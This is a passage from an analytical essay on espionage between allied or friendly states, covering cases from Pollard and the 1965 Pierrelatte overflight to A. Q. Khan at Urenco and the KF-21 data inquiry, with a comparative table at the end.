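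Israeli collection also exposes innocent people to suspicion. In 1997 the FBI said in an affidavit that David Tenenbaum, a civilian engineer at the Army's tank command, had admitted giving classified information to Israeli liaison officers for ten years. Tenenbaum denied it, and prosecutors never charged him. Clarke, writing soon after the affidavit appeared, treated the alleged admission as evidence of Israeli espionage. In 2008 the Pentagon's inspector general concluded that Tenenbaum had suffered religious discrimination.

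Also in 1997, press reports described an intercepted conversation in which Israeli intelligence officers mentioned an American source called "Mega". Israeli officials denied that Mega was a spy. When the Kadish case became public in 2008, Israeli officials said that prime ministers had forbidden spying in the United States since 1985. Kadish's espionage had ended that year, so his case does not contradict that claim.

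More recent public accusations have mostly concerned surveillance and have come from unnamed officials. In 2019, former American officials told Politico that Israel had probably placed devices for intercepting mobile phones near the White House, which Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu denied. These claims are much harder to assess than the cases of the 1980s because they have produced no trial or guilty plea.

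Pollard left prison in 2015, and his parole ended in November 2020. He moved to Israel that December, and Netanyahu met him at the airport. In January 2021 President Donald Trump pardoned Sella, whom American prosecutors had indicted in 1987 but never brought to trial.

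## Spying between the United States and France

The United States and France both signed the North Atlantic Treaty in 1949, and each has since spied on the other. American agencies watched France's nuclear weapons programme for decades, mainly to learn what France was building, when it would be ready and who else might share it. French intelligence collected technology and commercial secrets from American companies, including aerospace firms, to help French industry. American officials have used this contrast to defend spying on European companies, which they say is meant to catch bribery and dangerous arms sales. The contrast is convincing for nuclear weapons but much harder to check for aircraft.

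### American intelligence on the French bomb

The United States was interested in French nuclear work before the alliance began. In April 1945 an American and British unit seized Werner Heisenberg, other German nuclear scientists and an experimental reactor in a part of Germany that French forces were about to occupy. Richelson (2006), in *U.S. Intelligence and the French Nuclear Weapons Program*, writes that the United States wanted to acquire this German expertise and keep it from the French. In 1946, American officers passed on a rumour that some French scientists were willing to sell the techniques of atomic explosives to a small country.

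France tested its first nuclear bomb in the Algerian Sahara in February 1960. By then the CIA was collecting reports from human sources, and the National Security Agency (NSA) was intercepting French communications. In 1961 American officials discussed putting monitoring stations in Mali, Niger or Libya to detect French underground tests. When France moved its testing to the Pacific, the Americans sent ships, as well as aircraft that measured the electromagnetic pulse of each explosion.

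The United States also sent a U-2 spy plane from an aircraft carrier to photograph the new French test site at Mururoa. *Operation Fish Hawk*, an article in Intellipedia, the American intelligence agencies' internal encyclopaedia, dates this mission to 1964, while Richelson puts the only two carrier-launched overflights in 1966. The earlier date better fits the mission's stated purpose of collecting "baseline" photographs, since France expected to finish building the site in early 1966.

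American analysts needed the information because their estimates could be badly wrong. In July 1963 they thought France was probably not planning a land-based intermediate-range missile. By April 1964, according to Richelson, new information had drastically changed that conclusion.

### What Washington wanted to know about Pierrelatte

France's early bombs used plutonium from Marcoule, on the Rhône. France also wanted highly enriched uranium for a hydrogen bomb, and was building a plant to make it at Pierrelatte, 25 km north of Marcoule. The plant used gaseous diffusion, in which compressors push uranium hexafluoride gas through porous barriers. Molecules containing uranium-235 are slightly lighter and pass through slightly more often. Each barrier enriches the gas very little, so the gas has to go through a long series of them, which takes a lot of equipment and electricity.

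France publicly announced its gaseous diffusion plant at a conference in Geneva in 1958. At first the Americans largely accepted the French timetable. In *The French Nuclear Weapons Program* (1959), the CIA expected the plant to produce uranium enriched to about 3 percent by 1962. But the French had trouble with the compressor seals and barriers. In May 1963, CIA director John McCone and AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg told President John F. Kennedy that highly enriched uranium would not be available until 1967, a date the French armed forces minister had recently confirmed. In *Report on French Gaseous Diffusion Project* (1963), they estimated that the plant would cost about $2 billion once France had built the section for high enrichment.

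Kennedy's advisers worried more about who might help pay for the French programme than about its schedule. Bundy (1963), in *National Security Action Memorandum 241*, had ordered the report after hearing that France had asked West Germany for money, which both governments denied. McCone and Seaborg concluded that French officials had raised the subject with the West Germans, and possibly with the Italians. West Germany had promised not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory, but the treaty did not stop it from helping another country make them or from obtaining them abroad. German firms also knew a lot about industrial seals, so German engineers might have been more immediately useful to France than German money.

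The State Department's *Policy Recommendations NSAM 241* (1963) advised Kennedy that the agencies should "discreetly seek further information" on German and Italian interest in the plant "as a matter of top priority". According to an archive's summary of *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 22-68, 'French Nuclear Weapons and Delivery Capabilities'* (1968), Washington also suspected France of aiding Israel's nuclear programme. This suspicion gave it another reason to watch the French programme.

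Pierrelatte's secrets were valuable to Washington as information about France rather than as technology. The United States had been enriching uranium on an industrial scale since the Second World War, and its Portsmouth plant was already making uranium of a higher grade than France hoped to reach.

### The flight of 16 July 1965

On 16 July 1965 Captain Joseph Smith took off from Ramstein, West Germany, in an RF-101 Voodoo reconnaissance jet. According to Time, he had filed a flight plan for the Rhône valley with French air control half an hour earlier, giving his purpose as NATO training. He was making his second pass over Pierrelatte at 2,000 feet when a French Vautour interceptor drew up beside him. He made two more passes and flew back to Ramstein.

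The American authorities first denied the overflight and said a storm had apparently forced the aircraft to change course. But a French officer collected 175 photographs when Smith landed, according to The Press' *U.S. Apologises to France* (1965), a Reuters dispatch. If those were the only copies, the United States lost any intelligence from the flight within hours.

Smith later maintained that it was an accident. *An accident that almost broke up NATO* (2015), a blog post by the writer of a book on the Voodoo, relays his account. Bad weather over northern France and Germany had pushed a training exercise south, and he chose a thinly populated stretch of the Rhône. His charts marked Marcoule but showed no restriction at Pierrelatte. French officials found about two dozen pictures of Pierrelatte on his film and none of Marcoule. That count is consistent with the 175 in the Reuters dispatch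 if most of the frames showed the surrounding country.

The blog post is a weak source. It dates the flight to 16 April, based on Smith's careful records, but newspapers and the White House were discussing it as fresh news in July. It also repeats Smith's recollection that his commander accused him of overflying a restricted area about 250 miles away, although press reports had named Pierrelatte by the next day. It says he left as soon as he saw the interceptor, but Time reported that he went round twice more.

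The public record does not show whether anyone ordered Smith to photograph the plant. The documents from 1963 prove that Washington had a motive, but they concern foreign money and engineers, which a camera could not have detected. CIA's *The President's Daily Brief 17 July 1965* (1965) attributes the news of the interception to press services in Paris. The brief is partly redacted, but it suggests that the CIA learned of the flight from journalists. This makes a CIA operation less likely but does not rule out an Air Force one.

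Low-level photographs would still have been useful. Production dates in the N.Z. Press Association's July 1966 report *H-Bomb Capacity of France* suggest that two of the plant's four units were working at the time of the flight. The fourth, which would produce uranium for the hydrogen bomb, was not due to operate until 1967, and pictures could have shown how far its construction had got. American analysts also studied the transformers at foreign nuclear plants, especially Chinese ones, to estimate how much power the plants used and how much material they produced. The National Security Archive notes that they preferred oblique photographs for this, and an aircraft at 2,000 feet could take good ones.

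But the United States also had satellites that could photograph such plants without permission. Their cameras could distinguish objects a few feet across, and one photographed both Pierrelatte and Marcoule in June 1967. With that alternative, it would have been strange to send a pilot who told French air control where he was going, flew past the target four times in daylight and surrendered his film. These facts fit a careless pilot's training flight over a conspicuous industrial site better than a planned espionage mission. The best evidence against this reading is the two passes after the interception.

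### How France reacted

France opened an inquiry and called the incident "unprecedented". A week later the American chargé d'affaires in Paris apologised and promised measures to prevent it from happening again. Charles Lucet, the senior French diplomat who received him, replied that France considered the matter closed.

French officials still made political use of it. They told reporters that NATO's rules did not respect its members' sovereignty enough and that France would propose changes. In August the weekly *Le Nouvel Observateur* claimed that French security services knew of more than 60 CIA agents in the country and had orders to watch Americans as well as East Europeans. The magazine listed France's bomber bases and the reactor for its first nuclear submarine among the agents' targets, according to The Press' *French Warned Of American Spies* (1965). It also said that some industries,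 including electronics, had been warned not to employ trainees. A Gaullist weekly, *Nouvel Candide*, suggested that the Americans had photographed Pierrelatte so that they could bomb it if a war forced them to abandon Europe. It attributed this theory to de Gaulle without giving a source.

According to the blog post on Smith's flight, the affair led de Gaulle to expel American forces from France, a decision he announced in March 1966. This is unlikely, because he wanted the troops out in late 1964, before the flight, for reasons that Peyrefitte, his information minister, explains in the memoir *This was de Gaulle* (1997). The flight gave him another argument for something he had already decided to do.

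It did not delay the plant either. France began producing uranium enriched to more than 90 percent on 29 March 1967, according to The Press' *Enriched Uranium* (1967). McCone and Seaborg had correctly predicted the year. Washington then reversed its policy and secretly helped France with its nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles, according to History News Network's *Documents from Nixon and Ford Administrations Show U.S. Assistance* (2011). American aircraft and ships were nonetheless still measuring French tests in 1973 and 1974, so the quarrel with de Gaulle cannot have been the only reason for the surveillance.

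### The French target list of 1993

Pierre Marion, who ran France's foreign intelligence service in 1981 and 1982, later said openly that he had set up a branch to collect technological and commercial secrets, including from companies in allied countries. In a 1991 interview with the American network NBC, he argued that France and the United States were allies in politics and defence but competitors in business and technology. He reportedly credited this work with helping France win a large order for Mirage fighters from India. In such contests, the most useful secret is often a rival's price, because a seller who knows it can undercut it.

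In April 1993 the Knight-Ridder newspapers described a 21-page French document they had received from an undisclosed source. It set out what French intelligence wanted to learn from 49 American companies and 24 financial institutions. The companies included Boeing, McDonnell Douglas and Hughes Aircraft, a General Motors subsidiary that made missiles, radars and communications satellites. The targets made commercial sense because France had strong manufacturers in the same markets, several of them state-owned.

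Hughes announced that month that it would skip the Paris Air Show in June, after the CIA had warned that the company was a target. The decision was a public rebuke, but Hughes probably gave up little, since defence budgets were falling and a large stand at Paris was expensive. Other big American manufacturers still went. Keeping engineers at home for ten days does little to protect a company if an intelligence service is also trying to recruit its employees.

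The French government never publicly acknowledged the document as its own, and no court or official inquiry established who wrote it. It is probably authentic, because the CIA's warning to Hughes is good evidence that American intelligence took it seriously, and Marion's statements and the CIA's public accusation against France in 1996 make such a list plausible. But a list of targets shows only what someone wanted, and does not prove that France obtained anything from Hughes, Boeing or the others.

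In February 1995 France made a complaint of its own, asking five Americans, four of them diplomats, to leave the country for economic espionage. According to French press accounts, the CIA had been trying to learn, among other things, France's position in world trade talks on film and television.

### EADS, Eurocopter and the NSA's search terms

The European aircraft industry had largely merged by the time of the next major disclosure. EADS, formed in 2000 from French, German and Spanish companies, owned Airbus and the helicopter maker Eurocopter. EADS has since renamed itself Airbus.

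In April 2015 *Der Spiegel* reported that Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had for years helped the NSA search for information on European targets, including EADS and Eurocopter. The NSA supplied "selectors", such as telephone numbers and email addresses. The BND searched for them in communications it intercepted at Bad Aibling in Bavaria and passed on the matches. It was supposed to reject selectors that violated German interests, but it received a very large number and checked them poorly. According to German press reports, the BND had told the chancellor's office about unwelcome American selectors by 2008.

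Airbus filed a criminal complaint against persons unknown on suspicion of industrial espionage. This was awkward for the German government because a German agency had helped a foreign one look into Airbus, which was partly German and a major supplier to the German armed forces.

A selector shows whose messages the NSA wanted, but not why it wanted them, what it found or who read the results. EADS built airliners in competition with Boeing, military helicopters for export, and the ballistic missiles that carry French nuclear warheads. An analyst might have searched for its name because of a bribe, an arms sale, a French missile or a competing bid.

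### The bribery defence

James Woolsey, who directed the CIA from 1993 to 1995, gave the best-known American defence of spying on allies in the *Wall Street Journal* in March 2000. He told European readers that "we have spied on you because you bribe". The United States had banned its companies from bribing foreign officials in 1977, while several European countries still let companies deduct such payments from their taxes in the 1990s. Woolsey said that when American intelligence caught a European firm paying bribes, the United States complained to the government whose officials were taking the money and did not tell the American competitor. He added that most European technology was not worth stealing. Other officials have also cited sanctions and the spread of weapons technology as reasons for spying. In 2014 President Barack Obama formally barred the collection of foreign trade secrets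 to give American companies a competitive advantage.

This argument is partly persuasive, because no public case shows an American agency giving a European aircraft design to Boeing or Lockheed. Such a programme would also be hard to run, since the United States has several rival private manufacturers and would have to choose which one to help. In France, the state owned or dominated the companies most likely to benefit.

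Investigators did find bribery at Airbus, formerly EADS. In January 2020 the company agreed to pay about €3.6 billion to settle bribery investigations by France, Britain and the United States. The American settlement also covered false or incomplete reports under arms export rules. This makes both official reasons for watching EADS plausible, but it does not prove that the selectors of the 2000s were connected to them.

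The defence of American spying is weaker on who gains, because a company can profit from intercepts without receiving any technology or even knowing about them. In 1994 Boeing and McDonnell Douglas won an aircraft order from Saudi Arabia worth about $6 billion. The *Baltimore Sun* reported the following year that the NSA had intercepted faxes and calls showing that Airbus agents were offering bribes to a Saudi official, and had passed this on to American officials who were promoting the American bid. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, acknowledged that when the United States complained to foreign governments about such bribery, the contract sometimes went to an American company.

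American collection also went beyond bribery and weapons. In June 2015, WikiLeaks published what it presented as a 2012 NSA order for information on French proposals for export contracts worth more than $200 million, in fields such as telecommunications, energy and transport. The order was not limited to contracts suspected of corruption. If the document is genuine, American analysts were reading about ordinary commercial bids, and outsiders cannot verify the government's assurance that no information from those bids reached a competitor.

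## Theft by partners in joint programmes: Urenco and the KF-21

States that develop a sensitive technology together have to share information they would normally keep secret. Sulzer was building a finished French design under licence, but in a joint programme the partners' engineers and subcontractors work on designs that are still changing, often in the same building. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, learned about the centrifuges of Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment consortium, while working for a Dutch subcontractor, and then built an enrichment programme in Pakistan. There is strong evidence that he took secret knowledge with him, although an appeal court overturned his only conviction. In 2024 South Korea investigated Indonesian engineers working on the KF-21, a fighter that Indonesia was helping to pay for. That case ended without a trial, and investigators reportedly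 found no theft of classified data.

### German centrifuges in a Dutch town

A gas centrifuge is a thin metal cylinder, filled with uranium hexafluoride gas, that spins extremely fast. The spin pushes the slightly heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, towards the wall, so the gas near the axis has a slightly higher share of uranium-235. The gas has to pass through many centrifuges in turn, as it does through the diffusion barriers at Pierrelatte, but centrifuges use far less electricity than diffusion. The cylinder has to survive enormous stress, so a metallurgist's knowledge is valuable.

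Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in London in March 1969 to develop the method together, with each building its own pilot plant. The British chose Capenhurst, where they already enriched uranium by diffusion, but the German plant went to Almelo in the Netherlands "for political reasons", according to Stichting Laka (2020), a Dutch documentation centre on nuclear energy. The reason was probably that an enrichment plant in West Germany would have alarmed the country's neighbours, despite its promise not to make nuclear weapons at home. German designs therefore ended up next to the plant of the Dutch partner, Ultra Centrifuge Nederland (UCN). The three governments signed their treaty at Almelo on 4 March 1970, and it took effect in July 1971.

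Pakistan was on good terms with all three Urenco partners, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany, but had no share in Urenco. It was a treaty ally only of Britain, through the defence pacts CENTO and, until 1973, SEATO. Unlike the Indonesians in South Korea, whose country was a partner in the KF-21, Khan came from outside the joint programme and gained access through one partner's subcontractor.

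### Khan's access

Khan studied in West Berlin, Delft and Leuven, then in May 1972 joined FDO, an Amsterdam firm that did research for UCN. According to Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005), Khan visited the Almelo plant within a week. He had no official clearance but went many times with his employers' consent. FDO wanted him to strengthen the centrifuges' metal parts, so it had an ordinary reason to show him the machines.

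Security at the plant was relaxed. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how*, the centrifuge building had a snack shop, workers without full clearance routinely passed through, and colleagues did not find it unusual to see Khan walking around with a notebook.

In late 1974 UCN gave Khan documents on two advanced German centrifuges, the G-1 and G-2, to translate into Dutch. Laufer reports that Khan had unsupervised access to them for 16 days. India had tested a nuclear device that May, and in September Khan had written to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his services. Khan's uncleared visits had begun two years before the Indian test, so he probably took the job without intending to spy and turned to spying later. But if Laufer's dates are right, Khan had already offered to help Pakistan when UCN gave him the German designs.

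Pakistan began buying centrifuge components from Urenco's European suppliers in August 1975. A physicist at the Pakistani embassy in Belgium approached a Dutch company for inverters, which control the speed of the motors. In October FDO moved Khan away from enrichment work, and on 15 December he left for Pakistan. A lawyer who had represented FDO later recalled that Khan was supposedly there on holiday and did not come back.

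### What the photographer reported

Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, is usually remembered as the colleague whose warnings were ignored. The best account of what he reported, and when, is *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), a memo by the Dutch interior ministry (Ministerie van BZK) on whether the state had mistreated him.

In 1975 Veerman telephoned FDO's parent company anonymously and told a director's secretary that he suspected a foreign colleague. When nothing seemed to happen, he rang again. The ministry could not establish whether he named Khan. Veerman told a government working group that in mid-1975 Khan had asked him to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. In 1976 he remarked to his supervisor that it was odd for a foreign colleague to see material for which Veerman had needed a security check. He kept the remark vague because he knew the supervisor and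 Khan got on well.

Veerman made a detailed report only in September 1976, nine months after Khan had left, at a meeting with the parent company's management and an officer of the BVD, the Dutch security service. In 1980 he told the police that he had alerted his superiors while Khan still worked there, which the ministry found hard to reconcile with the earlier records. His anonymous calls may explain the discrepancy, but they gave the company much less to act on than the later accounts suggest. Dirk van Delft, who wrote a sympathetic book about Veerman, doubts that taking him seriously would have stopped Khan, but thinks better intelligence work by the BVD might have.

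Khan had come under suspicion by 1975. Justice minister Piet Hein Donner told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, in January 2006 that a security official at the economics ministry had prompted Khan's removal from centrifuge work. A limited inquiry then found no grounds for further action. The move ended Khan's official access, but he kept whatever he had already copied or learned and still had friends at the firm.

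Khan continued to use them from Pakistan. In mid-1977 Veerman showed FDO's management a letter in which Khan asked him to photograph items that were state secrets. Veerman later told the BVD that a manager had called the letter dangerous for FDO and said it would be better to burn it. Veerman refused to hand it over, and in July 1979 he gave the BVD his correspondence with Khan. FDO also came under investigation for sending parts to Pakistan at Khan's request.

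The company had dismissed Veerman in July 1978, officially for lack of work. In 2020 the Dutch whistleblowers' authority found it plausible that he had lost his job because of his reports.

### What Khan took

By 1979 the public knew that Pakistan was building an enrichment plant. Dutch civil servants wrote a secret report on Khan. The government published a heavily edited version in 1980 but did not release the main text of the original until November 2005. Later accounts still differ on what he took.

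| Account | What Khan obtained |
|---|---|
| Secret report, 1979 | Could have gathered all the centrifuge knowledge at FDO |
| Public version, 1980 | No conclusive proof that he deliberately took or passed on secrets, but transfer to Pakistan through him plausible |
| *Nuclear Fuel*, a trade publication, 2005 | Know-how on three known designs and on a later Dutch one, the 4-M |
| Laufer, 2005 | Copied blueprints and contacts at nearly 100 suppliers |
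| Economics minister Laurens Jan Brinkhorst, 2006 | Probably no blueprints, but knowledge of the technology and its suppliers |

The 1979 and 1980 versions differ partly in wording, since being able to collect something does not prove that a person collected it. But according to Kernenergie in Nederland, a Dutch website on the history of nuclear power, the secret report also said that Khan had obtained parts of the very advanced 4-M technology, which the public version did not mention. Parliament therefore debated the affair for 25 years with a less serious account of the loss than the civil servants had.

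Brinkhorst argued that Khan had mostly reconstructed what he knew, and noted that Khan kept asking for details he lacked. The 1977 letter to Veerman is consistent with this, but also with Khan having some drawings and wanting the rest. Farah Karimi, a Green Left member of parliament, replied that international inspectors had found blueprints in Iran matching those Khan had taken from the Netherlands. Brinkhorst denied that the inspectors had any such evidence about Dutch blueprints.

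Pakistan's centrifuges show that the knowledge got through, on paper or otherwise. Laufer describes the P-1 and P-2 as adaptations of the German G-1 and G-2, while Stop Wapenhandel (2005), a Dutch campaign group against the arms trade, names two other designs alongside the G-2. Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978, less than two and a half years after Khan left Amsterdam. He later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, as he admitted on television in 2004. Urenco's partners therefore lost the technology first to a friendly state and then, through that state's chief engineer, to governments they would never have supplied.

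Britain, whose technology was also at risk, complained to the Dutch. In June 1979 the committee that supervised Urenco for the three governments agreed to review security. Margaret Thatcher raised the affair with the Dutch prime minister that December, and told parliament he had assured her that "everything possible was being done to prevent a repetition" (Hansard 1979). The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in April 1979, but after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan it needed Pakistan's help and imposed no serious sanctions.

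### A conviction that did not last

Dutch prosecutors opened a criminal case in 1981. They did not seek Khan's arrest because Pakistan would not extradite him. On 14 November 1983 an Amsterdam court convicted him in his absence and sentenced him to four years in prison.

An appeal court quashed the conviction because the summons had gone to an address where Khan was not living. Laufer's date for the ruling, 1985, is more plausible than Donner's, 1983, which would have left less than seven weeks for the appeal. Prosecutors closed the case in 1986. They did not know where to serve a new summons, and they expected at best another conviction in his absence. Laufer adds that they could not obtain any of the documents he had taken to Pakistan.

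Donner told parliament that the appeal had left the substance of the judgment untouched, and that Khan's involvement was therefore established. That is legally wrong, because a quashed conviction establishes nothing. The case against Khan rests on his letters, his access and the centrifuges he went on to build, which together are very persuasive.

Most of the criminal file has since disappeared. Two of the trial judges asked to see it around 2004, and the archive could not find it. The state archive inspectorate thought officials had probably destroyed it under the normal rules, but nobody had recorded the destruction. The inspectorate could not rule out that someone had borrowed the file and never returned it. The verdict and the record of the hearing survive.

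### Lubbers and the CIA

In August 2005 Ruud Lubbers, who had been economics minister in 1975 and prime minister from 1982, gave Dutch radio another explanation for why Khan had stayed free. Expatica's *CIA asked us to let nuclear spy go* (2005) reports his claim that the Netherlands held off acting against Khan in 1975 and 1986 because the CIA wanted to learn more about his activities. In an interview quoted in Dawn's *‘Dutch let Khan go at CIA’s request’* (2005), he said the American services "preferred not to arrest the man".

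Lubbers was well placed to know, and 1986 was the year prosecutors closed the case. One of the trial judges said the missing file made sense to her after his statement. Laufer's chronology presents the American requests as fact. Such requests are also plausible, because an intelligence service often learns more by watching a suspect than by arresting him.

Lubbers's account is open to doubt, though. Donner, who had read the interview transcript, said Lubbers was only describing what might have happened. He added that the intelligence services did not normally visit economics ministers in 1975. Remkes, the interior minister, said the AIVD, which had succeeded the BVD, knew of no such request. The dates are also a problem, because in 1975 the Dutch had only a vague suspicion and an anonymous tip, which was hardly a case for the CIA to stop. Laufer puts the requests in the late 1970s and early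 1980s, when Khan was already in Pakistan. Lubbers also had an interest in the explanation, since his ministry had been responsible for deciding who at Urenco needed screening.

The ministers' denials are not conclusive either. Remkes did not rule out contacts with foreign services, but would not say whether the BVD had discussed Khan with the CIA. Krista van Velzen, a Socialist member of parliament, said that Khan had returned to the Netherlands several times, sometimes with official permission. If so, the lack of an extradition treaty cannot fully explain why nobody prosecuted him again. The American State Department declined to comment on Lubbers's claim, saying the events were long past. Without a document or a named CIA witness to support it, the claim remains an allegation, and the Dutch failure to stop Khan in 1975 can be explained without it.

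### The storage drives at Korea Aerospace Industries

Indonesia has no defence treaty with South Korea, but it had agreed to contribute 1.6 trillion won (about $1.2 billion) to developing the KF-21 fighter. In return it expected technology, a prototype and a share of production. From 2016, its engineers worked at Korea Aerospace Industries (KAI), the manufacturer. Indonesia tried to renegotiate its share in 2018 and resumed payments only in 2022, so Korean officials already had doubts about their partner when the security case began.

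In January 2024 an Indonesian engineer tried to take a USB drive holding KF-21 data through a checkpoint at a KAI site, according to Overt Defense's *Indonesian Engineers Under Investigation For Alleged KF-21 Data Theft* (2024). South Korea's arms procurement agency, DAPA, made the case public on 2 February. The authorities barred the suspects from leaving the country. DAPA, the National Intelligence Service and the military's counterintelligence command investigated together before the police took over.

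Reports first described one engineer with a drive, then two suspects and finally five. The inquiry may have widened, or officials may have counted different groups. It was also unclear what the drive held. Daum's *Police to investigate Indonesian engineer for suspected jetfighter tech theft* reports that DAPA said the drive held classified data, but that the police had yet to examine whether it contained military secrets. The possible loss was serious because Korean engineers had developed four critical technologies for the aircraft themselves, including its radar. None of these early reports shows that the drive held radar data.

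Korean business press later reported that the agencies had ruled out any theft of classified data (The Aviationist, 2026). Daegu prosecutors reached their decision in about May 2025. Yang writes in *Will Indonesia Ultimately Walk Away from the KF-21 Joint Development* that they cleared the engineers under three laws, on defence technology, defence procurement and foreign trade, but suspended the indictment under a fourth, the Unfair Competition Prevention Act. In South Korea, a suspended indictment usually means that prosecutors think an offence took place but see reasons not to bring it to trial. The fourth law protects companies' trade secrets, so the remaining suspicion seems to have concerned KAI's business information and not state secrets.

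An Indonesian foreign ministry official said in June 2025 that prosecutors had "found no unlawful actions under relevant laws", according to the Indonesian National Police's *PTDI Technicians Cleared of Fighter Jet Data Theft Allegations in South Korea* (2025). This is accurate for only three of the four laws. No court has found any of the five guilty, and it would be wrong to call them spies.

The outcome is also imperfect evidence that nothing improper happened. KAI, the company whose secrets were supposedly at risk, had petitioned for leniency towards the engineers because it wanted a financial agreement with Indonesia. The Asia Business Daily reported that Indonesia had shown little interest in revising the contract during the investigation. Prosecutors may have found the case weak, or too minor to justify damaging an export deal, or both.

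### Indonesia's smaller share

In August 2024, while the engineers were still unable to go home, South Korea agreed to cut Indonesia's contribution from 1.6 trillion won to 600 billion won. The smaller payment also entitled Indonesia to less technology. The two governments signed the change at an arms fair in Jakarta in June 2025, soon after prosecutors dropped the case, and Janes reported that talks on dividing up production could now resume.

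Indonesia has since paid. In June 2026 an envoy said that it had settled its contribution, according to Antara's *KF-21 jet prototype ready for delivery to Indonesia* (2026). A Korean television report of 7 July, *인도네시아 KF-21 분담 미납금 636억 원 완납* (이, 2026), describes the payment of the last 63.6 billion won as recent. Either the envoy spoke shortly before the last payment was made, or the broadcaster reported it a few weeks afterwards. In June the governments were still discussing how to hand over the prototype, and in particular which technology would go with it.

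By then Indonesia had given up its plan to assemble the fighter at home and intended to buy finished aircraft from South Korea (Santosa, 2026, *Indonesia to buy KF-21 directly from South Korea, drops FAL plan*). The two sides have discussed 48 jets, but Indonesia was also considering other fighters, according to *Indonesia drops KF-21 co-production plans, eying stock warplanes instead* (Chavez, 2026). It had ordered 42 French Rafales in 2022. In September 2026 a Korean diplomat said that South Korea remained open to developing weapons with Indonesia and called the KF-21 experience an asset that had strengthened mutual trust (Indra, 2026, *South Korea open to future defense co-development with Jakarta despite fighter jet*).

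The partnership therefore shrank from joint development to almost an ordinary sale. The USB case damaged relations and delayed the talks, but it probably did not cause the change, because the arguments over money had begun about six years earlier.

### Where the barriers stood

Urenco's partners made formal arrangements for secrecy. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that by 1960 the United States had reached an understanding with the British, Germans and Dutch on classifying centrifuge technology, although Brinkhorst told parliament that it had not been secret until the early 1970s. The three partners signed an interim agreement on security on the same day as their treaty.

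These rules were meant to exclude outsiders, and each partner relied on the others to apply them. West Germany could not choose who read its designs at Almelo, and the Dutch relied on a subcontractor. Khan's background check suited the material he was hired to see. Remkes said that information at that level would now require only a search of existing records. He added that the Dutch had also asked the Belgian service about Khan, without result. Nobody seems to have repeated the check as Khan's work brought him closer to the centrifuges. The translation made this much worse, because a translator has to read the whole document, including parts that an engineer working on one component would never need.

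South Korea's problem was different because it had invited the Indonesians in and owed them some of the data. It had to separate the data it would share from the data it would withhold, inside one company and sometimes on one project. The press reports do not describe the access rules, but Kim writes in *KF-21 Data Leak Investigation Concludes Without Prosecution* that investigators suspected the engineers of accessing unauthorised information. If they had, KAI's internal controls had failed before anyone reached the gate. If they had only copied files they were allowed to read onto an unauthorised drive, the controls may have worked and the offence was much smaller. Sorting this out took more than a year, which suggests that the line between shared and withheld data was unclear even to the Koreans.

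Indonesia's entitlement to KF-21 technology depended on how much it contributed to the programme, which made limits on what it could learn harder to enforce. When its contribution fell, so did its entitlement, but its engineers had already worked on the aircraft for years, and Korea Aerospace Industries could not take back what they had learned. The arrangement also gave a partner short of money a reason to collect data while it still had access, although there is no evidence that the Indonesian government told anyone to do so.

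The KAI checkpoint caught a drive on its way out, but nobody at FDO or Almelo is known to have stopped Khan with a document. Brinkhorst said in the 2006 debate that knowledge in people's heads is much harder to control than goods. If he was right that Khan mostly rebuilt the designs from what he had learned, searching his bag at Almelo would have achieved little, while giving the German translation to someone with full clearance would have kept Khan from much of what he learned about the G-1 and G-2.

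## What the cases share and where they differ

The years in this table run from the probable start of the collection until someone in the targeted state noticed it or, where that date is unknown, until the arrest or charge.

| Case | Relation between the states | Supply refused beforehand? | Means of access | How the loss came to light | Years to discovery | Penalty | Strength of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
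| Mirage engine drawings (Switzerland and France to Israel) | Friendly neutral; former arms supplier | Yes, by French embargo | Licensee's engineer | Not recorded | About 1 | 4½ years' hard labour; attaché expelled | Conviction |
| NUMEC uranium (United States to Israel) | Friendly, no defence treaty | Sold only for research | Company president, allegedly | Shortage in the accounts | Unknown | None for theft; firm paid for the shortage | Unproved |
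| Plumbat yellowcake (Euratom states to Israel) | Friendly, no defence treaty | By France; other sellers wanted inspections | Sham buyer | No confirmation of delivery | Under 1 | None | Strong, untested in court |
| Krytrons (United States to Israel) | Arms supplier, no defence treaty | Yes, export permit | American trading firm | Not recorded | Up to a few | 40 months; $20,000 fine | Guilty plea |
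| Recon/Optical (United States to Israel) | Arms supplier, no defence treaty | No, Israel had ordered the camera | Visiting rights | Guards | At least 1 | $3 million award | Reported arbitration finding |
| Kadish (United States to Israel) | Arms supplier, no defence treaty | Some documents closed to foreigners | Arsenal library | Not disclosed | Up to 29 | $50,000 fine | Guilty plea to a lesser charge |
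| Pollard (United States to Israel) | Arms supplier, no defence treaty | Some intelligence shared, some withheld | Navy clearance | Colleague's suspicion | 1.4 | Life sentence | Guilty plea |
| Pierrelatte overflight (France to United States) | Treaty allies | No request recorded | NATO training flight | French interceptor | Same day | None; American apology | Flight proved, purpose not |
| French target list (United States to France) | Treaty allies | No request recorded | Unclear | Leaked document | Unknown | None; Hughes skipped an air show | List probably authentic, no loss shown |
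| NSA search terms for EADS (Europe to United States) | Treaty allies | No request recorded | Germany's intelligence service | Press report | Several | None | Targeting reported, purpose unknown |
| Urenco centrifuges (Netherlands to Pakistan) | Friendly; treaty ally of Britain only | No request recorded | Subcontractor's engineer | Suspicions of a colleague and an official | 1 to 3 | Four-year sentence, later quashed | Strong, no standing conviction |
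| KF-21 data (South Korea to Indonesia) | Programme partners, no defence treaty | Some data withheld | Engineers posted to the manufacturer | Checkpoint | Same day | Indictment suspended | Reportedly no classified data stolen |

How a loss was discovered depended on what was taken. Both uranium cases came to light through paperwork, but no inventory revealed that a document had been copied. In the copying cases where the means of discovery is recorded, someone had seen odd behavior, such as Pollard leaving with classified papers. Kadish's case, in which nothing was ever missing, took the longest to discover.

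### Refusal of supply

One explanation for these thefts is that states steal what their allies will not sell them. This fits the Mirage drawings, the krytrons and, in part, the yellowcake. In each case a supplier had refused Israel or attached conditions, and Israel then turned to covert acquisition. A refusal can also motivate the person who carries out the theft. Frauenknecht cited the French embargo as one of his concerns, according to the Los Angeles Times.

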